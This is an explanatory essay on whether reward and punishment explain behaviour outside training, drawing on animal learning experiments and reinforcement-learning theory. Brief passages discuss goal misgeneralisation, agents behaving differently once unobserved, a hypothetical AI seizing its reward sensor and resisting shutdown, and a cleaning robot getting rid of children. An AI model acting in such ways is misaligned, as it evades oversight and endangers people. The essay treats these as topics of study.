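# Do reward and punishment explain behaviour outside training?

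## What does it mean to explain behaviour by reward and punishment?

Rewards and punishments are consequences that change how likely an animal, a person or a machine is to repeat what it has just done. Experimental psychology and reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, have both built theories on them. Psychologists have studied the effects of consequences since the 1890s, when Edward Thorndike timed cats as they learned to escape from latched boxes and reach food. From the 1930s B. F. Skinner recorded how often rats and pigeons pressed levers or pecked keys for a reward. Reinforcement learning took much of its vocabulary from psychology. Its engineers give a program a number after it acts, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high numbers more common. Neuroscientists linked the two fields in the 1990s, when they noticed that the firing of dopamine neurons in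 monkeys behaved much like an error term in one of these algorithms.

Theories of both kinds explain behaviour well in the setting where rewards and punishments are given. It is harder to say what they imply about an animal outside the laboratory or a program after training, and people make this harder by using a few words loosely.

### Reinforcement in a lever box

*The Role of the Lateral Habenula in Punishment*, a study of a small region of the rat brain, describes a typical experiment. Experimenters restricted the rats' food and three days later placed them in a chamber with two levers. At first every press produced a grain pellet. The experimenters shaped the behaviour by hand in rats that did not learn it on their own. Over the next seven days, a press produced a pellet only about once every 30 seconds.

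*Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons* reports a cleaner comparison. Eight mice could press two levers. For the first two sessions, pressing one lever only lit a small light above it, pressing the other had no effect, and the mice seldom pressed either. From the third session, pressing the lever with the light also triggered a half-second burst of activity in the animal's dopamine neurons. Presses on that lever then increased until about the fifth session and ended far above presses on the other. The new consequence explains the increase, because the mice, the chamber and the light had stayed the same, and a mouse that had merely grown restless would have pressed both levers more.

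Psychologists call it reinforcement when a consequence makes the behaviour before it more likely, and they call such a consequence a reward. A punishment is a consequence that makes the behaviour before it less likely, as a mild shock after each press of a lever might. Because these definitions depend on the consequence's effect, a food pellet that doesn't change a well-fed rat's behaviour is not a reward in this sense, and ending something unpleasant can reinforce behaviour just as food does.

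Defining reinforcement by its effect on behaviour risks making explanations circular. If the only evidence that pellets reinforce pressing is that rats press for pellets, then "the rat presses because pellets reinforced pressing" adds nothing to the observation. The explanation becomes informative when the same pellets also reinforce pulling a chain, or when a theorist can predict what the rat will do in a chamber that never delivers pellets.

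Extinction is the decline of a learned response when its reinforcement stops. The experimenters in *Exposure to Kynurenic Acid during Adolescence Increases Sign-Tracking and Impairs Long-Term Potentiation* used it because their rats had learned to press the right-hand lever in an earlier experiment, and the habit would have interfered with the new one. For an hour a day over four days, both levers were available but pressing them had no effect. By the fourth day, the two groups of rats were pressing the right lever 0.98 and 1.27 times a minute, and the left lever 0.46 and 0.39 times. The right lever still drew more than twice as many presses, which suggests that four hours without reward had not fully erased the earlier training, although a preference for that side unrelated to training would produce the same result.

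### Reward as a number in training

In reinforcement learning, the learner is an agent, a program that observes its situation, picks an action, and observes what comes next. Its policy is the rule, often a neural network, for picking actions based on what it observes. A reward here is the number the training algorithm uses to adjust the agent, and a negative number serves as punishment. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment onward. Many algorithms discount the return, so later rewards count for less.

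Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find a coloured object in a maze. Reaching the object gave a reward of +1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave −0.1. Without discounting, an agent that arrives on its fifth step has a return of 0.6, one that arrives on its tenth has 0.1, and one that wanders for all 200 permitted steps has −20. Shorter routes therefore earn higher returns, even without an instruction to hurry.

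How does a number change a policy? The simplest answer is the policy-gradient update:

Δθ = α × R × ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, of which Brown and Young's agents had 4.8 million, and πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy assigns to action a in situation s. The last factor, the gradient of that probability's logarithm, is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the action just taken more likely in the same situation. The logarithm corrects for frequency, since otherwise common actions would gain simply by coming up more often. R is the reward, or the return where an episode has many steps. Its size sets how far the parameters move, and its sign determines whether the action becomes more or less likely. The step size α keeps any single experience from counting too much.

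Suppose an agent has one parameter, θ, and can either press a lever or leave it alone. It presses with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), so the chance is even when θ = 0. Starting there, the agent presses the lever and receives a reward of 1. The gradient of the log-probability of pressing is 0.5, so with a step size of 1, θ rises to 0.5 and the probability of pressing rises to about 0.62. A reward of −1 would have lowered the probability to about 0.38, and a reward of 0 would have left it unchanged.

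So the basic update produces no extinction. When the lever stops producing rewards, the multiplier is zero and the habit stays as strong as it was. Engineers usually subtract a baseline from R, often an estimate of the reward expected in that situation, so a missing reward makes the multiplier negative and weakens the habit. Once developers freeze the parameters, however, neither reward nor its absence can change the policy, whereas a rat goes on learning after the pellets run out.

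In this formula, reward only scales an adjustment after the agent has acted. The policy takes the situation as its input, and the formula doesn't require that input to contain any information about reward.

### Three claims about reward

"It does that because of reward" can mean at least three things. It may be a historical claim that past rewards made this behaviour more likely than it would otherwise have been. Experimenters can test this by giving similar animals different histories, or by giving two levers different consequences, as with the mice. A positive result doesn't establish what the animal is trying to get now.

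An explanation by reward may instead be a claim about present motivation, that the agent acts in order to get reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) offers a test for this, defining a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. A human reward optimizer would choose the brain's reward signal without the pizza over the pizza without the signal. The definition concerns choices, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

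Turner's second example is a machine whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the trash going in. This does not settle whether a machine that discovered the button would rather press it than collect trash, and Turner expects that in general it would not. The argument is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which repeat what was rewarded before. The expectation is less secure for model-based methods, which plan using a learned model of how the world works.

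The broadest claim, known as the reward-is-enough hypothesis, is that reward maximisation explains intelligence in general. A psychologist can hold that food pellets shaped a rat's lever pressing, and even that the rat presses the lever to get pellets, and still reject the idea that reward maximisation explains perception or language.

In ordinary life too, a person's present motive can differ from the rewards that shaped their behaviour. A woman whose parents praised her for tidying may now simply dislike mess, and tidy a flat that no one else will see. The praise explains how her habit arose, but not much about her present aim. Her neighbour, who heard this morning about a cash prize for the best-kept garden, is weeding to win it. The prize explains the neighbour's present aim, but it has not yet reinforced any behaviour.

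### Four ways of leaving the training setting

Machine learning researchers call a situation out of distribution when it is unlike those in training. The term covers several kinds of change, and an explanation that holds under one may fail under another.

The reward may stop while everything else stays the same, as when the mouse's lever no longer works. How long the behaviour then lasts depends on whether the learner is still learning.

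The surroundings may differ from those in training. A rat may find a lever in a strange room, and Brown and Young showed their agents shapes that had not appeared in any training maze. The learner's behaviour then depends on what it treats as similar to its earlier experience.

Cues that always occurred together in training may later appear separately. An agent that has only ever gone to a red cross may have to choose between a red diamond and a blue cross, and either choice fits its training equally well. If the designers cared about colour and the agent goes to the cross, this is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new environment competently pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training.

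Finally, the agent may learn that it is unobserved. To learn this, it must be able to represent whether someone is watching, so this case applies mainly to people and some AI systems. For an AI, the observer is often a grader, which is any process that scores its output in training, testing or use.

Being observed can be treated as one more cue that used to accompany reward, but it deserves separate discussion because it bears directly on motivation. A driver might keep to the limit on a road with speed cameras and then learn that the cameras are broken. If past fines have made driving slowly a habit, the habit should continue for a time. A driver who slows only to avoid the next fine has reason to speed up at once, before making any unpunished trips. Switching the cameras off in secret would distinguish the two drivers less well, because both might go on as before until they found that speeding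 no longer led to fines.

### Two cues and one reward

The case of separated cues allows an exact treatment. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for classical conditioning, the kind of learning in which an animal comes to expect one event, such as food, from another, such as a tone. The animal need not do anything to earn the food. The rule's central idea is that animals learn only when something surprises them:

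ΔV = salience × (λ − total V)

V is the associative strength of a cue, or how strongly the animal expects the reward from it. λ is the strength that the reward can support, and "total V" is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. The bracket is therefore the surprise, or the difference between the reward the animal got and the reward it expected. Salience, which Hanover College's *The Rescorla-Wagner Model of Classical Conditioning* lists among the model's parameters, sets how fast a cue gains or loses strength. The full rule has a second rate that depends on the reward, which is set to 1 here.

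Suppose a light with salience 0.3 and a tone with salience 0.1 always appear together, a reward of 1 always follows, and both cues start at zero.

| Trial | Surprise | Light afterwards | Tone afterwards | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.588 | 0.196 | 0.784 |
| In the limit | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

The surprise is the same for both cues on every trial, so the light, which is three times as salient as the tone, gains three times as much. Learning stops when their total reaches 1, with the light at 0.75 and the tone at 0.25.

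Suppose the saliences are swapped in a second animal, so that the tone is the more striking cue. Its total takes the same values on every trial, and it also ends up expecting the reward perfectly, but with the light at 0.25 and the tone at 0.75. The two animals would be indistinguishable from their training records. If stronger associations produce stronger responses, as is usually assumed, the first animal should respond strongly to the light alone and the second weakly. So we can't tell from an animal's success in training which cue will govern its behaviour when the cues appear separately.

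Earlier training can also affect the outcome. If the light has already reached 1 by itself before the tone joins it, no surprise remains and the tone gains nothing. As the rule predicts, rabbits that had learned to expect a puff of air to the eye after a tone learned little about a light that experimenters later added to it, while rabbits without the earlier training learned about the light normally. *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model* reviews the rule's successes and failures. In one well-known failure, the rule implies that unrewarded trials erase the association, yet extinguished responses often return after a rest.

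To find out which cue controls a behaviour, experimenters have to present the cues separately or in conflict. Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026), in *Focused and distributed*, taught six pigeons to sort patterns of five coloured circles into two categories. One circle identified the category perfectly. Of the other four, three were typical of the right category and one of the wrong one, so a bird could do equally well by ignoring the perfect circle and following the majority of the other four. The test patterns left out one kind of cue or set the perfect circle against most of the others. The birds got food whichever answer they gave on these trials, so that the test would not teach them to prefer one.

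In an earlier experiment with seven features, Castro and other researchers had fitted a model of attention to pigeons' choices and concluded that the birds spread their attention over several features, although one would have been enough. Studies that recorded where pigeons peck had suggested that the birds focused more narrowly on the relevant features, but in those studies the other features carried no information.

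## Can reward maximisation explain intelligence in general?

The behaviour of rats in lever boxes and agents in mazes is easy to explain by reward, because an experimenter chose and recorded the reward. Some founders of reinforcement learning think reward can explain everything an intelligent being does. They have made one claim about goals and a stronger one about abilities.

### From goals to abilities

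Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004 (quoted in Bowling, Martin and colleagues, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, 2022). According to the hypothesis, everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives, called reward. Winning at chess, staying warm and raising a child would each amount to maximising some reward. The hypothesis does not specify how intelligent the agent has to be.

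In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all then at the AI company DeepMind, proposed that an agent's intelligence and its associated abilities can be explained as a means of getting as much reward as possible. They applied this to knowledge, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation, imitation and general intelligence. Researchers had usually given each ability its own objective, such as labelling pictures correctly for perception or parsing sentences for language. Silver and colleagues thought that the single objective of maximising reward could produce them all.

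Silver and colleagues' argument depends on rich environments. Suppose a squirrel is rewarded for being less hungry. In a real wood, it has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them on a branch in the wind, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. None of these abilities is rewarded directly, but a squirrel without them would go hungry. It would need much the same abilities if the reward were survival time or freedom from pain, so Silver and colleagues expect intelligence to depend little on which reward the agent has. They suggest that even a reward of +1 for each round pebble might lead an agent to study tides, drive vehicles, persuade people to help and set up a pebble-collecting company.

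Explaining intelligence through reward maximisation also gives a reason for each ability. An objective such as "label the picture correctly" describes the ability to tell a crocodile from a log, but the reward explains why an animal would bother to tell them apart.

Silver and colleagues' best evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this it learned openings, tactics and when to play safe, which earlier Go programmers had tried to build separately and then struggled to combine. But Go is a very small environment. Silver and colleagues call the step from Go to general intelligence a conjecture, offer no guarantee about how quickly an agent would learn, and accept that learning would fail in some environments.

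Silver and Sutton restated the position in a 2025 book chapter, "Welcome to the Era of Experience". The leading AI systems were then large language models, which developers train first to predict human text. Silver and Sutton argued that human data was reaching its limits and that the next generation of agents would learn mostly from the results of their own actions. They wanted rewards based on measurements in the world. For example, an agent asked to improve someone's fitness might get a reward computed from heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's feedback would adjust the formula. The choice of reward matters much more in this version than it did with the pebbles, because the agent's actions affect a user. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agreed that powerful future AI would in many ways resemble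 MuZero, a DeepMind game player from 2019 that plans with a learned model, more than a language model. But he strongly disagreed that anyone knows how to make such an agent care about human welfare.

### A reward for every behaviour

"It maximises some reward" is true of anything that follows a fixed policy. Take any policy π that picks one action in each situation, and define this reward:

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

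An agent that follows π receives a reward of 1 at every step, and no agent can receive more. If each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it, the return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. So π is optimal, whether it describes a chess champion, a rat that walks in circles or a heater stuck on full.

Someone who knows only that a squirrel maximises some reward can't rule out anything it might do tomorrow. Explanations of lever pressing risk the same circularity. To make a prediction, the theorist has to name the reward before observing the behaviour. If the reward is a full stomach right now, a squirrel that has just eaten should stop burying nuts. If it keeps burying them, the theorist can say that it is also avoiding future hunger, but then has to specify in advance how much future hunger counts.

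Silver and colleagues accept that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour, but their claim is that abilities will arise from a reward that nobody chose to produce them. Researchers can test this by fixing the pebble reward, putting a learning agent in a complicated environment and seeing whether it starts to talk. AlphaZero comes closest to such a test, because its designers fixed the reward beforehand and did not reward openings or tactics. The squirrel is much weaker evidence. Silver and colleagues suggest hunger, survival time, pain and reproductive success as possible rewards for it without settling on one. That is consistent with their view that many rewards would do, but it doesn't help a biologist predict how a particular squirrel will behave.

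### Two rooms and two buttons

Although it is easy to make one policy optimal, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some sets of policies, no Markov reward makes every policy in the set optimal and every other policy worse. Markov rewards are the ordinary kind, which depend only on the current state and action.

Suppose a machine moves back and forth between rooms A and B whatever it does, and in each room it presses a left or a right button. Its owner doesn't mind which button it presses, as long as it presses the same one in both rooms. The four fixed policies are LL, RR, LR and RL, with the button for room A written first. The owner wants LL and RR to be optimal and the other two worse.

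The buttons don't affect how often the machine visits each room, so the return of any policy is a sum of two parts. Let A(L) be everything the machine earns in room A, after discounting, if it always presses left there, and define A(R), B(L) and B(R) in the same way. Then:

return(LL) + return(RR) = A(L) + B(L) + A(R) + B(R) = return(LR) + return(RL)

If LL and RR both earn the maximum, M, the returns of LR and RL must also add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so each equals M, and all four policies are optimal. The owner can't make LL and RR both better than LR and RL even if the two needn't be equally good, because that would make the left side of the equation larger than the right. A reward of 1 for every left press, for instance, makes LL the best policy and RR the worst.

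Abel and colleagues use the mirror image of this task, in which the agent must take a different action in each state. Swapping the names of the buttons in one room turns one task into the other. In a more natural case they give, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No reward based only on position and action makes those four policies better than all the others. Such tasks are not rare. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward that could express them, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies were less alike.

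One of their theorems shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward suits all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will end up in after training may therefore be unable to write a reward that describes the task everywhere.

The two-room problem is easy to fix by counting the last button pressed as part of the state. A reward of 1 for repeating the last press then gives the owner exactly what they wanted.

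### The conditions under which the hypothesis holds

Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. They show that Sutton's hypothesis holds for Markov rewards if and only if these preferences satisfy five axioms.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced four of them in the 1940s as a theory of rational choice under risk:

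- Completeness: the agent can compare any two prospects, even if it is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

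These four conditions alone are enough to give every history a utility. The reward for a step can then be the amount that step adds to the utility, so the hypothesis holds in a loose sense. But such a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes the need for memory. It makes utility follow this rule, where t is one step and h is the history after it:

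u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. Putting the same step in front of two histories adds the same reward to both and multiplies the gap between them by γ(t), so the gap can shrink or disappear but can't reverse. Yet in the two rooms, the owner prefers left in B after a left press in A, and right in B after a right press in A. At least one of these preferences breaks the rule, whatever the owner thinks of the buttons in B on their own.

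The reward hypothesis is true of a well-defined class of goals, and describing the state in more detail will bring some other goals into that class. It is less clear whether the hypothesis is true of people. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that human choices depart from the von Neumann–Morgenstern model. Bowling and colleagues answer that having a goal is different from the behaviour that results from pursuing it. That is a reasonable defence of a claim about goals, but it doesn't help a psychologist predict what someone will do next.

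These theorems do not refute *Reward is enough*, because Silver and colleagues' argument needs a reward that brings out intelligence, not a reward for every conceivable task.

### Several goals and one number

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that maximising reward may explain intelligence, but deny that the reward can be a single number. Animals want food, water, company and freedom from pain, and a driverless car should be quick, cheap to run and safe. Silver and colleagues had written that one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums miss some good compromises.

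Suppose a taxi can take three routes. The first scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, the second scores 0 for safety and 10 for speed, and the third scores 4 for each. A passenger who wants at least 3 for each will take the third. But if the routes are ranked by a weighted sum of safety and speed, with weights that add up to 1, the third always scores 4 and the better of the other two always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights will select the third.

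A single number can still favour the compromise if the designer doesn't add the scores together. If the taxi's reward is the lower of its two scores, the compromise gets 4 and the other routes get 0. But no single number can represent the ranking if safety has strict priority over speed and both vary continuously. Strict priority means that no gain in speed, however large, makes up for any loss of safety, however small.

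In practice, engineers approximate a strict priority by adding scores with different weights. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training AI search agents on a score for the answer plus 0.25 times a score for progress in retrieving information, with both scores between 0 and 1. Retrieval can add at most 0.25, so the better answer is certain to rank higher only if its score is more than 0.25 above the other's. A perfect answer therefore always outranks a worthless one, but an answer that scores 0.3 with full retrieval progress gets a total of 0.55 and outranks an answer that scores 0.5 with none.

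Another option is to give the agent several rewards at once, the subject of *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023). Bowling and colleagues agree that this can express more tasks than a single reward, but point out that every extra task breaks at least one of their axioms. Giving one goal strict priority over another, for instance, breaks continuity. That conflict can be seen as a fault in either the hypothesis or the goal. Most people who say that safety comes first would still drive to the shop for milk, accepting a small risk for a minor benefit, so continuity may describe their preferences better than strict priority does.

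Sutton makes a similar argument in an interview, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). He said people think of a car, a house and their relationships as separate goals, but these are all ways of getting one reward, and people are good at trading them off. Asked about motives such as curiosity, he accepted that reward might have several dimensions. He called the idea that reward is a single number his null hypothesis and intended to keep it for as long as he could.

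Vamplew and colleagues also cite biological evidence against a single reward. Animals need to respond to pain immediately, but they can leave hunger for hours or days. One region at the front of the brain seems to value different goods on a common scale, but it values food more when the animal is hungry. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a single reward can vary with hunger as long as hunger counts as part of the agent's state. But it does show that predicting an animal's choices requires the function that turns hunger, thirst and pain into a number, which *Reward is enough* doesn't supply.

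Their remaining objection is that the pebble collector could be dangerous, like the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. This is a reason not to build a pebble collector. But if someone did build one and it became that powerful, Silver and colleagues would have been right that maximising reward can produce general intelligence.

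### Circular definitions and old theories

Herbert Roitblat, a cognitive scientist, thinks *Reward is enough* is too vague to be wrong. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, he argues that Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure that success by reward, and then offer reward maximisation as the explanation of intelligence. He compares this to a candidate in a Molière play explaining that opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to induce sleep.

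Sutton more or less accepts the definition. In an AIhub interview, he told the psychologist Stephen Hanson that an agent with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". When Hanson asked why the paper had so little about how agents build models of the world, Sutton replied that reward is enough for the problem but not for the solution. This is the best answer to Roitblat, because a clear statement of a problem can be useful before anyone knows how to solve it. But it concedes a lot, since reward then explains a child's language only in the sense that talking brings rewards.

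Roitblat also disputes the evidence from AlphaZero. Its designers gave it the rules, a representation of the board, a list of possible moves and a method for searching through them. It never had to discover that it was playing a game or which actions counted as moves. Reward selects among the actions an agent can already produce, so a mouse thrown into a cave doesn't learn to fly like a bat. Silver and colleagues can reply that they never required an agent to start without knowledge. They say that evolution or a designer may have to supply some, since a newborn gazelle has to run from a lion before it has learned anything. That answers the objection, but it makes AlphaZero's success evidence for reward combined with a good deal of human design.

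In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) discusses another of Silver and colleagues' examples, a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. They say the robot must learn to recognise utensils, predict mess from conversation and encourage children to be tidier. Glukhov answers that it could instead get rid of the utensils, the pets and the children. To prevent this, the designer has to add constraints, which build human intelligence into the robot.

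His example also weakens the argument from rich environments. A robot that emptied the house would need perception and planning, but afterwards it would not need to converse or coax children. A complicated environment requires an ability only if the agent has no easier way to get the reward. Silver and colleagues say little about when that is so.

Glukhov traces the idea to two older ones, the economist's view that people maximise wealth and the behaviourist's view that reinforcement produces behaviour. He thinks the economic view fails for inventors, who on average gain little or nothing from their inventions, and for criminals, many of whom would earn more over a lifetime from lawful work. Silver and colleagues can partly answer this, because their agents have limited memory and time, and a criminal who misjudges the odds may be maximising badly. A theorist could also add a sense of calling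 to the inventor's reward or excitement to the criminal's, but adding rewards after the fact again makes it possible to find a reward for every behaviour.

Silver and colleagues distinguish their view from behaviourism on the grounds that their agents build and use internal states. Sutton told AIhub "we are not behaviourists", since people in his field spend their time studying what goes on inside the agent. Glukhov replies that even radical behaviourists accepted inner states but treated them as secondary to the history of reinforcement. Both have a point, because reinforcement learning research is full of learned models and predictions, but *Reward is enough* deliberately leaves the agent's workings aside. Roitblat, too, sees the paper's argument as a repeat of Skinner's account of language, which the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked in 1959.

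### Loosemore's ladder

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive psychologist, had made the comparison with behaviourism several years earlier in *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, an essay he posted on the discussion forum LessWrong around 2016. He accepts that reinforcement learning works for small tasks with a clear reward and short sequences of action, but argues against the idea that it could control a whole mind.

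Loosemore's main reason is the delay between behaviour and reward. A student puts up with years of poverty at college and gets a good job at the end, but hasn't learned to do this by going to college many times before and being rewarded. Someone who solves an equation with L'Hôpital's rule, a method from calculus, didn't find it by trying random actions in a library. Theorists can deal with such cases by adding memory, planning and a model of the world. Loosemore argues that these additions then explain the behaviour, while the reward becomes one parameter among thousands. He says psychologists had seen this by the 1960s and gave up on reinforcement as a general theory.

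Loosemore also criticised stories about dangerous AGI. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had described how a far more capable successor to DeepMind's Atari player might seize control of its own reward sensor and stop people from switching it off. Loosemore thought this scenario was inconsistent, because crude reward learning could only control a system too simple ever to outwit humanity. He thought a system clever enough to do so would treat reward as one influence among many, and that its designers could easily build in checks against tampering.

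Commenters disputed several parts of this argument. Kaj Sotala said that reinforcement learning now means a type of problem, and that any method that solves it counts, including one that plans. Loosemore replied that such methods again relied on the extra machinery, and asked why such a sophisticated system should end up maximising one number. The commenter gjm checked Karnofsky's post, the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety organisation) and the index of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and found nobody who assumed that reinforcement learning alone would produce superintelligence. Loosemore said that people fell back on this assumption in conversation, which readers could not check. Another commenter argued that the danger doesn't depend on the design, because any system with preferences might find a way to satisfy them only nominally.

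The essay also contains a prediction. Loosemore believed that the computing power needed for reinforcement learning grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task, and he gave a ladder of examples, partly in jest:

| Task | Computing power needed, according to Loosemore |
| --- | --- |
| Balancing a stick | A hobbyist's circuit board |
| Flying a model helicopter | A PC |
| Playing Go or Atari games | Tens of thousands of processor cores |
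| Running an artificial rat in the real world | More than all the computers on Earth |
| Cooking a meal | All the computing power in the local galactic cluster |
| Being as clever as Winnie the Pooh | Every molecule in the universe, turned into a computer |

The claims about the upper rungs have not held up. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Nvidia used reinforcement learning in simulation to teach a four-legged robot to cross uneven ground. Training took about twenty minutes on one graphics processor, and the policy then worked on the real robot. A rat also finds food and avoids cats, so crossing uneven ground is only part of that rung. In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported that reinforcement learning had made a pretrained robot model faster and more reliable at jobs such as making espresso. This training did not take a galaxy, though such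 jobs are well short of cooking dinner.

The clearest test resembles Loosemore's own example of the student with an equation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers and for setting out its work in the required format. The model had already learned to predict text, so it did not have to discover calculus by pressing keys at random. During reinforcement learning, its accuracy on a hard American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

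Loosemore's point about extra machinery holds up better than his ladder. By DeepSeek's figures, text prediction took about 2.7 million processor-hours and the reinforcement learning about 100,000, or less than 4% as much. The reward could strengthen good reasoning only because the pretrained model already produced some, as Roitblat's remark about selection would suggest. But the reward still mattered, since training with it greatly raised the score of the same starting model. One commenter on Loosemore's essay had proposed almost this combination, in which large-scale learning from raw data would supply the concepts and a simple reinforcement learner would act on them.

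The same record is awkward for *Reward is enough*. Silver and colleagues expected language in its full richness to arise from the pursuit of reward, but in these systems most of it came from predicting what people had written. Their doubt that prediction would be sufficient by itself has held up better. Loosemore dismissed the AGI stories because he thought no one could build a highly capable system with reinforcement learning in a central role. Developers now build such systems routinely, so answering the stories depends instead on whether training by reward makes an agent want reward.

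## Which behaviour could classical reinforcement theory not explain?

Loosemore thought psychologists had given up on reinforcement as a general theory by the 1960s. By then, evidence against it had been growing for thirty years. The classical theory held that a reward strengthens whatever response came before it, in much the same way for every animal, response and cue. In 1956 the psychologist Gregory Kimble wrote, in a passage that Myers quotes in a textbook, that experimenters could condition just about any activity to any stimulus the animal could perceive.

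### A maze without food

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of rats through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and the third found it only from day 11. All the rats were hungry, according to the labels in Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*.

If habits form only through reward, the late-fed rats should have barely begun to learn the maze by day 11. Yet by day 12, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, they were doing as well as the rats that had found food every day. Ormrod (2008) notes that the late-fed rats even overtook the others. Tolman concluded that they had learned the layout while wandering and had no reason to use it until there was food. Psychologists call this latent learning.

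One objection is that the unfed rats did get some kind of reward. Ormrod points out that both unfed groups improved a little before any food appeared, which might have been reinforced by leaving the maze or satisfying curiosity. Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, reports that defenders of the theory had made the same kind of argument about an earlier maze study by Hugh Blodgett, proposing a drive to explore. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a review of 48 introductory textbooks, counts it as an error to say that such experiments proved unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement.

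That correction is fair, but a mild reward for wandering doesn't easily explain how fast the rats caught up. Weak reinforcement should have produced a weak habit, which a single meal should not have made strong. A simpler explanation is that the rats already knew where the turns led, and the food changed how they used that knowledge.

### Pellets that make a rat ill

About fifty years later, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) tested whether a rat presses a lever because it expects a particular food. Their rats earned one kind of pellet by pressing and got another kind free. The experimenters then took away the lever and made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds. When they brought the lever back, it no longer delivered anything. Rats pressed less if they had come to dislike the pellets they used to earn than if they had come to dislike the free ones.

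Both groups had the same history of rewarded pressing, and both had been ill. Pressing had never led directly to illness, and it produced no pellets in the final test, so the pellets themselves couldn't have put the rats off then. The history of reward for pressing therefore can't explain the difference between the groups. The rats seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are bad.

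This procedure is called outcome devaluation. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it changes after devaluation, and a habit if it doesn't. Adams reported in 1982 that rats with much more practice kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. Habits also form more readily when food becomes available after a varying interval than when it depends on the number of presses, perhaps because pressing faster on an interval schedule earns hardly any extra food. During training, habitual and goal-directed pressing may look the same.

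### Planning with a learned model

Reinforcement learning now has an explanation for both results. A model-free learner stores a value for each action and adjusts it when the action turns out better or worse than expected. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and calculates the value when it needs it:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s. The sum covers every situation s′ that might come next, and P is the learned probability of each. R(s′) is the reward the agent expects there, V(s′) is the value of the best it can do from there on, and γ is the discount.

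Suppose that a press brings a pellet half the time, that a pellet is worth 1 and that nothing afterwards matters. Both kinds of learner value a press at 0.5. Then illness lowers the value of a pellet to −1. The model-based learner recalculates the value of a press as −0.5 and does not press. The model-free learner still has a stored value of 0.5 and keeps pressing until enough unrewarded presses have lowered it.

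Tolman and Honzik's maze, which had fourteen choice points, works similarly. Without food, every route is worth 0, so a rat has no reason to prefer a short one. With food worth 1 at the end and γ at 0.9, the direct route is worth 0.9¹³, or about 0.25, at the first choice, while a route with two wasted steps is worth about 0.21. A model-based rat can work this out after one meal. In the simplest model-free method, the value of each choice is updated only from the value of the next one. The first rewarded run therefore gives value only to the last turn, and the first turn gains none until the fourteenth run. Some model-free methods credit the whole run at once, but they also credit any blind alleys the rat entered.

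Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain contains both kinds of learner, one that plans and one that uses stored values, and relies on whichever is less uncertain. Planning makes good use of limited experience, so it should dominate early in training. Stored values become dependable with practice, so they should take over later, which fits Adams's results with well-practised rats.

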